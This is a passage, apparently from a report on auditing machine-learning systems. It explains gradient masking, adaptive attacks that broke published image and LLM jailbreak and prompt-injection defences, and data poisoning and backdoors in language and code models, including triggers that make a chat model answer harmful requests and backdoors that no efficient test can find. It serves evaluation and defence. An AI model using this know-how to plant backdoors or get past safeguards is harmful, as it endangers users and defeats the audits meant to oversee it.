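The best entry scores nearly 30 percentage points higher than the method of Mądry and colleagues. An attacker can still make the best entry misclassify about a fifth of the images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

MeanSparse, a component that developers add to an already trained network, would rank first on AutoAttack's figures alone. Testers who adapted PGD to that component lowered the figure by 2.18 points. Another MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08 to 68.94 per cent in the same way. Testers used a simpler attack on the Stable Neural ODE, which also worked better than AutoAttack. They computed adversarial images on the network that the Stable Neural ODE was built from, then used those images against the Stable Neural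 ODE itself.

Four of the 99 entries have a lowest known figure more than one point below AutoAttack's. This suggests that AutoAttack is reliable for ordinary networks, but the leaderboard excludes many of the defences for which AutoAttack is most likely to give too high a figure. The lowest known figure can also fall only if somebody attacks the model again.

### How gradient masking hides a weakness

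An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients are useless, whether or not the model is robust. Researchers call this gradient masking, and a developer can cause it without meaning to.

Suppose the developer of the linear classifier adds a step that rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before applying the weights. A tiny change to a feature now almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero at nearly every input and PGD stays at its random starting point. The auditor has in effect tested the model on randomly perturbed inputs, and reports a robust accuracy of 97.7 per cent, the same as the ordinary accuracy.

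The rounding has not made the classifier any safer. If the feature values are spread evenly, lowering a feature by 0.05 lowers its rounded value by 0.1 about half the time, so the average drop is still 0.05. An attacker who ignores the rounding and changes every feature in the direction given by its weight therefore still shifts the score by about 500, and the true robust accuracy is still about 0.1 per cent. An audit that used only PGD would have a sensitivity close to zero for this fault, however many images it used.

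Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence can deprive an attack of a useful gradient, and they give a way around each. The defence may include an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. The tester then runs the model as it is but computes the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced that operation. The defence may also make random choices each time it runs, so that a gradient computed for one set of choices is misleading for the next. In that case, the tester averages the gradient over many random choices. Finally, the defence may pass the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large. The tester then rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the repeated computation drops out of the gradient.

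Even an auditor who cannot build such attacks can look for results that should be impossible. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker with white-box access should do at least as well as one without. Raising the limit on the size of the change should raise the success rate, and with no limit, every attack should succeed on every image. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. If a developer's results break one of these rules, the attack was probably not working.

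Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, showed such a sign in its published results, where an auditor could have spotted it. The defence replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, much like a thermometer scale. Its developers reported 80 per cent accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67 per cent on adversarial images made on a different network.

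The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. Some defences mask gradients without showing any of the signs, so passing the checklist does not prove that the attack was sound. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

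### Adaptive attacks on image classifiers

A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after the developer has fully specified it, using everything known about how the defence works. Researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks on published defences that did well in their developers' tests.

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, keeping to the threat model stated in each paper. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The table compares some of the developers' figures with the new ones. The rows cover different image collections and sizes of change, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

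| Defence | Developers' figure | After re-evaluation | Weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | The developers' own attack was weak |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | As above |
| Image transformations such as compression | over 60% | 0% | The developers found no white-box attack that worked |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | The attack covered only a few fixed patterns |
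| PixelDefend, which "purifies" images | 46% | 9% | The developers thought an attack on the whole system too costly |

Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues in which a model learns from images altered by an attack, was one of the two defences that held up. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below 47 per cent, which was consistent with the original claims. The version with thermometer encoding scored 30 per cent under the better attack, so the extra defence had made the model weaker. Its developers had trained it on images produced by their own weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

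The developers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack covering many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues showed that averaging the gradient over a sample of patterns was enough.

Tramèr and colleagues put the share of developers who tested their defences with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got around every one. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of a model without the defence.

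They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period was worthless, and they say that some of the techniques may still help. They had shown that an adaptive test by the developer was weak evidence of robustness. Many developers had reused an attack that had defeated some earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Others had given the attack the wrong goal. For example, a defence might combine a classifier with a detector for suspicious images. An attack might then score each altered image by adding up how wrong the classifier is and how normal the image looks to the detector. The highest total might go to an image that looks normal to the detector but that the classifier labels correctly. In that case, even a perfect search for the highest total would fail, although an image that fools both parts might exist.

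Tramèr and colleagues used no new technical tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They read each paper and its source code, guessed where the defence might fail, tried an attack and revised it. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which would mean that auditors cannot rely on a standard tool alone. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, has an entry on RobustBench. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which makes the output change abruptly and leaves the gradients useless for guiding an attack. AutoAttack reduced the entry's accuracy to 18.50 per cent, and extra runs of two of AutoAttack's component attacks reduced it to 7.40 per cent. On a different network with the same defence, the adaptive attack reduced accuracy to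 0.16 per cent.

An auditor who wants to repeat this kind of work needs the model's weights, either the source code or a full description of the defence, and time to try several ideas. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences, but an auditor of a commercial system often cannot.

### Defences for language models

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a language model to produce something its developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for another person. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated twelve published defences against one or the other of these attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

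Those papers had generally used either a fixed list of old attack prompts or a general-purpose attack program that had a small computing budget and wasn't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how researchers tested image classifiers a decade earlier. They used four methods: gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning (a second language model proposes attacks and learns from the results), a search that keeps and varies the most promising prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

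| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
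| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that the model can still repeat a secret key | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a different task and compares | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

By contrast, attacks from a benchmark's fixed list had a success rate as low as 1 per cent against the two defences in the first row, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2 per cent. An audit that reused the list would have passed all three defences.

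These rates do not measure the chance that a single attempt will work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a large computing budget, and the tests differed from one defence to the next. They accept that a filter can still be useful for stopping many careless attackers, even if a determined one can always get past it. But they do not accept that a defence is secure just because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of processors.

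The search succeeded against MELON in 76 per cent of cases without any information about the defence, and in 95 per cent with the paper and the code. An auditor with black-box access and no documentation would have measured a rate close to the lower figure, and so underestimated what an attacker who had read the paper could achieve.

People also did better than the automated search. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human participants 100 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it counts a success by any one of several hundred people. Even so, an automated audit would have missed attacks that people found, often with little feedback from the system. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers about every defence in place. They also checked every successful attack by hand instead of relying on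 a judging model.

Earlier in 2025, Rando and colleagues argued that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. The re-evaluation most directly supports the claims that they are harder to solve and evaluate. Developers can use PGD in both the training and final testing of image classifiers, but gradients are a poor guide to which word to change in a text. Developers of language models therefore cannot train against the worst attacks or test for them automatically.

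Rando and colleagues describe two more difficulties for auditors. First, a developer might filter the model's output with the same language model that the auditor uses to judge harmfulness. The filter then removes every answer that the judge would mark as harmful, so the system gets a perfect score even if it still gives harmful answers that the judge misses. Second, companies often update their models without announcing it. If an attack that worked in March fails in April, an outsider can't tell whether the company fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that prompt.

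Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, held by some researchers, that several imperfect layers of defence may together make attacks rare enough. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters too, though they tested most defences one at a time. An auditor of a layered system should attack all the layers together.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate's guarantee does not depend on how clever the attacker is. The best-known method for certifying large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It works with any classifier. The method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an image, records the predicted class, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the class predicted most often.

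Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, with $p$ above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within Euclidean distance

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

To see why, consider an attacker who moves the image by a distance $d$. The move changes how often the noisy copies fall in the region where the original classifier gives the winning class. Among all regions with the same starting probability $p$, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that worst case the probability drops from $p$ to

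$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This is the formula that gave the exact distance to the nearest error for a linear classifier, with $p$ equal to one minus the error rate in noise. For other classifiers it is a guaranteed minimum, but only for the smoothed version. A company that certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the original has no guarantee.

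If $\sigma = 0.5$, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. An auditor can't observe $p$ directly, but if about 300 noisy copies all get the same class, she can be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is at least 0.99. She can then be equally confident that no change of length below 1.16 can alter the answer.

Now compare this with the threat model on RobustBench, in which an attacker can change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8/255. If the attacker uses the full allowance everywhere, the change has length

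$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

The certificate does not cover it. It would cover a uniform change of 5/255 but not one of 6/255. It does cover changing a single colour value from 0 to 1, because that change has length 1. The certificate can therefore cover an extreme change to one value but not a barely visible change to all of them.

The certificate is correct, but a buyer worried about 8/255 attacks can't learn from it whether the largest of them would succeed. To cover them all with the same noise, $p$ would have to be about 0.99975, and to establish that, an auditor would need the classifier to give the same answer on nearly 12,000 noisy copies of each image. The developer could instead raise $\sigma$ to 0.75, but the original classifier would then have to recognise images through noise whose standard deviation is three quarters of the range from black to white.

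Other proofs apply directly to the 8/255 limit. The small network in the RobustBench table has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 per cent. The true figure on the test images lies between the two, so an auditor knows it to within 0.4 percentage points. But this network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. The leading model is far more accurate, at 73.71 per cent under attack, but the leaderboard lists no proof for it.

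Neither bound is useful if the limit on changes is wrong. An applicant to the invented lender might be able to change two fields on her form freely but none of the others. A certificate covering small changes to all 30 fields would not cover large changes to those two. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is hard to say what a certificate for a language model should prove, because nobody has agreed on a limit for changes to its input.

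### Whether real attackers work this way

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that most of this research concerns attackers who hardly exist. They say that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why the people who run machine-learning systems have not made these defences a priority.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no real incident involving adversarial examples or gradient computations. A security company then gave them data from a phishing detector in commercial use. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

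Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. Researchers who only count queries would miss this difference in time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

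Later papers have taken up the argument. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks and finds that some were carried out by academics with no malicious purpose and others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot see the gradients of such a system or query it freely, and they can't change the features of network traffic independently because the features constrain one another. The paper repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a gradient-based intrusion, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than reporting a new search.

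The lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because incident databases contain only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and a successful evasion may never be discovered. Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Gradient-based testing is also useful even if no attacker ever computes a gradient, because it is the quickest way for an auditor to find out whether a harmful input exists within the threat model. An attacker may find the same input by trial and error, or by a method not yet invented. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) sketches an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step, without using a gradient. A list of known attacks goes out of date when someone thinks of a new one, but a certificate or a well-supported estimate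 of robust accuracy still applies if the new attack stays within the same limit.

Many real attacks fall outside the threat model being tested, and for these the objection is much stronger. The phishing pages that were unlike anything in the training data were not small alterations of familiar pages, so a test with changes of 8/255 to each pixel would not have predicted those failures, however good the attack algorithm. This is a reason to choose a different threat model, such as any page that still imitates a bank and collects passwords, and then look for the worst case within it.

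The objection is weakest for language models. People already write jailbreaks by trial and error and post them on social media, and in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, human participants did better than the automated search. Having skilled people try to break the system is therefore the most realistic and most severe test available.

The two sides still disagree about whether the resources an attack requires should matter. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include those resources, including human effort, because a real attacker will choose the easiest way to reach the goal and a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge still has value. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, and would not call a model more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Which view suits an audit depends largely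 on how long people will rely on the result. If operators update a spam filter every week, the easiest current attack is the main concern. The difficulty of an attack today is a poor guide for a model that will stay in use for years, because an attack that takes an expert a month to develop may take almost no effort to use once she has published the code.

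## Corrupted training data and why ordinary tests miss it

The robustness figures in the previous section and ordinary accuracy figures both depend on correct labels. The labelled test examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so if that source is corrupted, a test may count the model's mistakes as correct answers.

### Four kinds of fault

Some faults are accidents. A clerk may enter the wrong label, or a supplier may deliver the same record twice. Someone joining two tables may attach one customer's repayment history to another customer's application.

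Other faults are deliberate. An attacker may try to lower the model's overall performance, which researchers call an availability attack. She may instead try to cause wrong answers on one subject, such as the safety of a particular drug, without changing the model's other answers, or she may plant a backdoor.

The table compares two ways of testing for these faults. A clean test set contains correctly labelled records collected separately from the training data. A same-source test set is a random sample of the data that the developer also trains on.

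| Fault | Would a clean test set reveal it? | Would a same-source test set reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, scattered at random | Yes, if they lower accuracy | Partly, but some correct predictions also count as errors |
| Wrong labels that follow a pattern | Yes, if the affected cases are common | No, the model's copied mistakes count as correct |
| Duplicates | Yes, the score is lower than on the same-source set | No, they raise the score |
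| Faulty joins | Usually | No, if the join affected both parts alike |
| Poisoning that lowers overall performance | Yes | Only if the poisoning did not reach the test records |
| Poisoning aimed at particular answers | Only with enough questions on that subject | No |
| Backdoor | Only if the trigger is present | No, records with the trigger carry the attacker's label |

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider poisoning that lowers overall performance relatively easy to detect with benchmarks. That is true if the benchmark is independent of the poisoned source. Suppose a saboteur adds a faint mark to every picture in a collection, with a different mark for each class. A classifier trained on some of these pictures learns to identify each class by its mark, so it scores well on the rest of the collection but fails on pictures from anywhere else.

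### Why splitting the data does not help

A random split makes the training and test records alike, so it puts about the same proportion of every fault in both.

Let $\tilde{y}$ be the recorded label of an input $x$ and $y$ the correct one. The test set estimates how often the prediction $h(x)$ differs from $\tilde{y}$, while the lender wants to know how often it differs from $y$. The two can disagree only on records with a wrong label, so

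$$\big|\Pr[h(x) \neq \tilde{y}] - \Pr[h(x) \neq y]\big| \;\le\; \Pr[\tilde{y} \neq y].$$

The test score can be too high or too low, depending on what the model has learned. Suppose that 3 per cent of the labels in the invented loan data are wrong at random, and that the classifier's true error rate is 8 per cent. The measured rate is then about 10.5 per cent, because the test counts a correct prediction as an error when the label is wrong. The audit would therefore reject the lender's true claim that the error rate is below 10 per cent.

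Now suppose the wrong labels follow a pattern. One supplier recorded its defaulted loans to seasonal workers as repaid, and these loans make up 3 per cent of the records. The classifier learns to approve such applicants, and the test counts each approval as correct. If the measured error rate is 8 per cent, the true rate is 11 per cent.

Duplicates also make a model look more accurate than it is. If 2,500 of the 10,000 test loans are copies of training loans and the classifier has memorised their outcomes, all 800 errors fall among the other 7,500. The error rate on new applications is then 10.7 per cent, rather than the 8 per cent measured on the full test set.

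A faulty join can do more damage. Suppose it adds to each past application the number of reminder letters the lender later sent. The classifier can predict defaults from this field almost perfectly in both the training and test data. New applicants have received no reminder letters, so the classifier approves all of them.

A backdoor can even raise the test score. Suppose an employee of the data supplier adds 420 invented loans to the 210,000 records that the lender splits into training and test sets. Each invented loan contains the trigger and the label "repaid". About 400 of them land in the training set and 20 in the test set. The classifier learns to approve applications with the trigger, so it approves all 20 in the test set. The auditor's test doesn't reveal the backdoor, because these approvals match the labels and count as correct predictions.

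### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten of the most widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm compared each label with a trained model's prediction and flagged the examples most likely to be wrong. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged example, or each one in a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

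On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.54 per cent, far too low to explain the gaps between ordinary and robust accuracy there. In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, 2,916 of the 50,000 labels (5.8 per cent) were wrong.

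These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only flagged examples. For ImageNet, experts later reviewed about 1,900 images, including one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes. They found label errors in 16 per cent of the unflagged images, which brings the estimate for the whole set close to 20 per cent. But in more than half of those cases, both the original label and a second label fitted the image.

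Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking changed drastically on the 1,428 images for which most workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. The large models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes, as one would expect if the training labels contain the same kinds of mistake.

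Northcutt and colleagues then simulated noisier collections by removing correctly labelled images. When the share of originally mislabelled images rose from 2.9 to 9 per cent, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Someone choosing between them by the original labels would still have picked ResNet-50.

The method may exaggerate the advantage of the ResNet models, because a ResNet-50 helped pick out the suspicious ImageNet images and suggested every corrected label. The study also leaves open whether the large models learned the errors from the training data or their developers tuned them to the test images.

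An auditor cannot rely on test sets with wrong labels to check very low error rates. If she measures an error rate of 2 per cent and knows that 3 per cent of the labels are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent.

### Test images that flatter a poor model

A test set with correct labels can still mislead if someone has altered its inputs. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues looked for small changes to images that would make a bad model give the right answer. They reversed a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), so that each step made the correct label more likely, and they changed each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range.

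One network trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels correctly classified 9.8 per cent of the unaltered test images, about the same as guessing, and 100 per cent of the altered ones. A network trained on poisoned images went from 11.1 to 100 per cent. The method even worked on a simple, untrained network with random weights, which went from 8.6 to 99.6 per cent. The changes were hard to see and the labels were correct, so an auditor looking through the test images would probably have found nothing wrong.

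Adversarial training made the method less effective but did not stop it. A network trained this way correctly classified 84.1 per cent of the unaltered images and 96.9 per cent of the altered ones, so the changes still hid about four fifths of its errors. Tao and colleagues add that someone could use such changes to hide an availability attack, which a test would normally expose.

They computed the changes with full knowledge of each network and did not test whether images altered for one network would also inflate another's score. A stranger who posts altered pictures online might therefore achieve little, but a developer who supplies both the model and the test images has the necessary knowledge. The auditor's best protection is to collect some test images herself and compare the model's score on them with its score on the developer's images.

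### False medical facts

Poisoning aimed at particular answers can go undetected even when the test set has not been tampered with. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on medical language models by inserting false medical text into The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They targeted some medical concepts and used others as controls. They report that even a small amount of false text could produce harmful models. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

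Poisoning that targets a single subject can have little effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a clean model answers 60 per cent of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, and five of the questions concern the subject the attacker chose. Even if poisoning makes the model get all five wrong, its score falls by at most half a percentage point, which is well within the sampling margin of about 3 points either way. A few dozen questions on the right subject would probably expose the fault, but the auditor doesn't know which subject that is.

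Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check can run on every answer, so no one has to guess in advance which subject was corrupted, but it works only for statements the database covers. The researchers also put the false text into the training data themselves, so the simulation does not show how easily an outsider could get it past a developer's filters.

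An attacker can also plant false facts by changing a model's weights directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The paper confirmed this on a set of 1,025 false facts. An auditor who inspected only the training data would find no sign of such a change.

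### How many documents a backdoor needs

An attacker who puts text on the web for developers to collect cannot control what share of the training data it becomes. Earlier studies assumed that an attack needed a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

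Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The larger models generally learned from proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. They then gave the trained models 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured how disordered the output was.

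Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size tested write gibberish when the trigger was present, while their text stayed coherent without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest model, but the additional clean text made almost no difference to the attack's success.

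Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the attack worked. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, even when the prompt contained a similar phrase. An auditor who guessed the trigger almost correctly could therefore have seen normal behaviour.

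Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. A more complicated behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code for one company, may need more documents. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

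The largest of the 72 models is also much smaller than today's leading models. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size, which goes beyond what the experiments tested.

But getting 250 documents into a training set seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27 per cent of a typical training collection through Wikipedia alone, more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a lone security researcher planted a backdoor in the language model DeepSeek R1 through text in public code repositories.

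### How rarely a random test contains the trigger

If a trigger occurs once in a billion natural inputs, the probability that 10,000 random test inputs contain it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10{,}000} \approx 10{,}000 \times 10^{-9} = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. By the reasoning behind the $3/n$ bound, the auditor would need about three billion random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger even once.

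An attacker can easily make a trigger this rare. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that activate only when two conditions hold at once. If one condition holds in one in a million inputs and the other independently holds in one in a thousand, both hold in one in a billion.

Testing on documents held out from the training collection hardly improves the odds of detecting the corruption. If a collection of a billion documents includes 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 10,000 contains 0.0025 of them on average. An auditor would have to draw 400 such samples to expect to find one.

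The auditor also has to recognise the bad output when she sees it. Gibberish is obvious, but a security flaw in a page of generated code looks like an ordinary mistake. An auditor with white-box access can instead use scanners that search the model itself for signs of a trigger.

### Screening the training data

An auditor with outside-the-box access can look for the poisoned documents directly. Suppose she runs an automatic screen on the same billion documents, and it catches 90 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones.

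| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | 225 | 25 |
| About a billion clean documents | about 1 million | about 999 million |

The screen may well be worth using as a filter. A developer who deletes everything it flags loses 0.1 per cent of her text and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who knows about the filter could plant 2,500 documents, of which about 250 would remain, or write documents that the screen is likely to miss.

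But the same screen cannot prove that anyone poisoned the data. Only about one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about eight working years. The total number of flags can't reveal the poisoning either, because a clean collection of this size would also produce about a million flags, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, and the poisoning adds only 225. A false alarm rate of 0.1001 per cent instead of 0.1 would add 1,000. For half of the flags to be genuine, the screen could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 4.4 million.

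Screening gives clearer results when the fault is common. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues, an average of 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong across the ten collections. The algorithm flagged about 11 per cent of the ImageNet images, but the expert review suggests that it still missed more than two thirds of the errors.

Screens designed or adapted to find poisoned code have also missed most of it. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested four screens against eight attacks on code-completion models, which suggest the next lines of a program. The attacks teach a model to suggest insecure code. CodeQL, which checks code for known security flaws, missed between 47 and 100 per cent of the poisoned files, depending on the attack, and missed all of them for four of the eight attacks. A language model that looked for the poisoned files missed 62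 to 89 per cent, and two methods that sorted the files into groups missed 55 to 91 per cent.

Some poisoned records contain nothing a reviewer would call an error. Tao and colleagues note that standard data cleaning can remove meaningless images and wrong labels, but not images that an attacker has altered slightly and labelled correctly.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

Corrupted training data is much easier to find once somebody has seen a bad output. Data attribution is the attempt to work out which training examples caused a particular output. Some methods use gradients saved during training, but Gao and colleagues point out that developers of large models typically don't keep them. Measuring the influence of millions of files on one output would also take too much computing.

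Their own tool, CodeTracer, needs only the training files and a report of the bad completion, including the prompt that led to it. It works in three steps:

1. A language model summarises what is unsafe about the completion and ignores details such as the names of variables.
2. A second program compares the unsafe code with every training file and keeps the 500 files most similar to it.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

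Most tests used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files. Ten other tracing methods missed between 17 and 100 per cent, though several were designed for different problems, such as finding which retrieved passage misled a chatbot. The attacks succeeded on 17 to 89 per cent of the target prompts before the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had identified, and on 3 per cent or less afterwards. Two attacks designed to evade the tool raised its miss rate only to 5 and 2 per cent. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

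The false alarms are a bigger problem than the paper's reported rate of 0.00 suggests. The rate is that low because CodeTracer wrongly flagged only 25 to 72 of the 80,000 clean files, but in every main test with 20 poisoned files, it flagged more clean files than poisoned ones. The rate is low partly because the second step discards nearly all the clean files before they reach the language model. The model wrongly flagged roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the clean files it did judge. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the insecure patterns in the study are common in ordinary code, so a low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files also contain such code.

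A trace is therefore weak evidence of who did what. A flagged file written by an attacker can look the same as one written by a careless programmer. Signed data records could show who supplied the file, though not why. CodeTracer also assumes that the reported completion is genuine, so someone could submit a fake one to cast suspicion on innocent files. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports first.

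These error rates are low enough for a developer dealing with an incident. Deleting 72 clean files out of 80,000 does almost no harm, and one person could read all the flagged files in a few days. The screen in the billion-document example left a million documents to review because it searched for anything suspicious, whereas CodeTracer starts from one known piece of unsafe code.

Tracing tools limit the damage after a bad output comes to light, and each incident gives auditors a known pattern to include in later tests. Their developers can fairly argue that the tools shouldn't be judged by how well they find poisoned data in advance. But an auditor who examines a model before its release usually has no bad output to start from, so tracing does not make that audit more sensitive. If the trigger is rare enough, the attacker may be the first person to see the bad output and has no reason to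 report it.

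## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided that certain standard assumptions of cryptography are true. Neither better screening for poisoned files nor a bigger budget for trying test inputs would help an auditor find such a backdoor.

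### The bank that outsources its loan classifier

In their example, a bank hires a company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier that uses each applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out records, a check Snoogle would find hard to cheat on. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, will get it approved. Only Snoogle can work out the right change, and it sells this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

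The backdoors in the previous section had a fixed trigger, such as a phrase, and anyone who learned it could use it. Snoogle instead uses a secret key to compute a change, which can differ from one application to the next. The backdoor also differs from ordinary vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, because Snoogle can plant it even if honest training would have produced a classifier that small changes could not fool.

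### What "undetectable" means

Let $h$ be a classifier from the honest training procedure that the bank asked for, and $\tilde{h}$ one from Snoogle's procedure, which also produces the key. Both procedures make random choices, so each could produce many different classifiers. A test $A$ is any program that examines a classifier and either reports a backdoor or reports nothing. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

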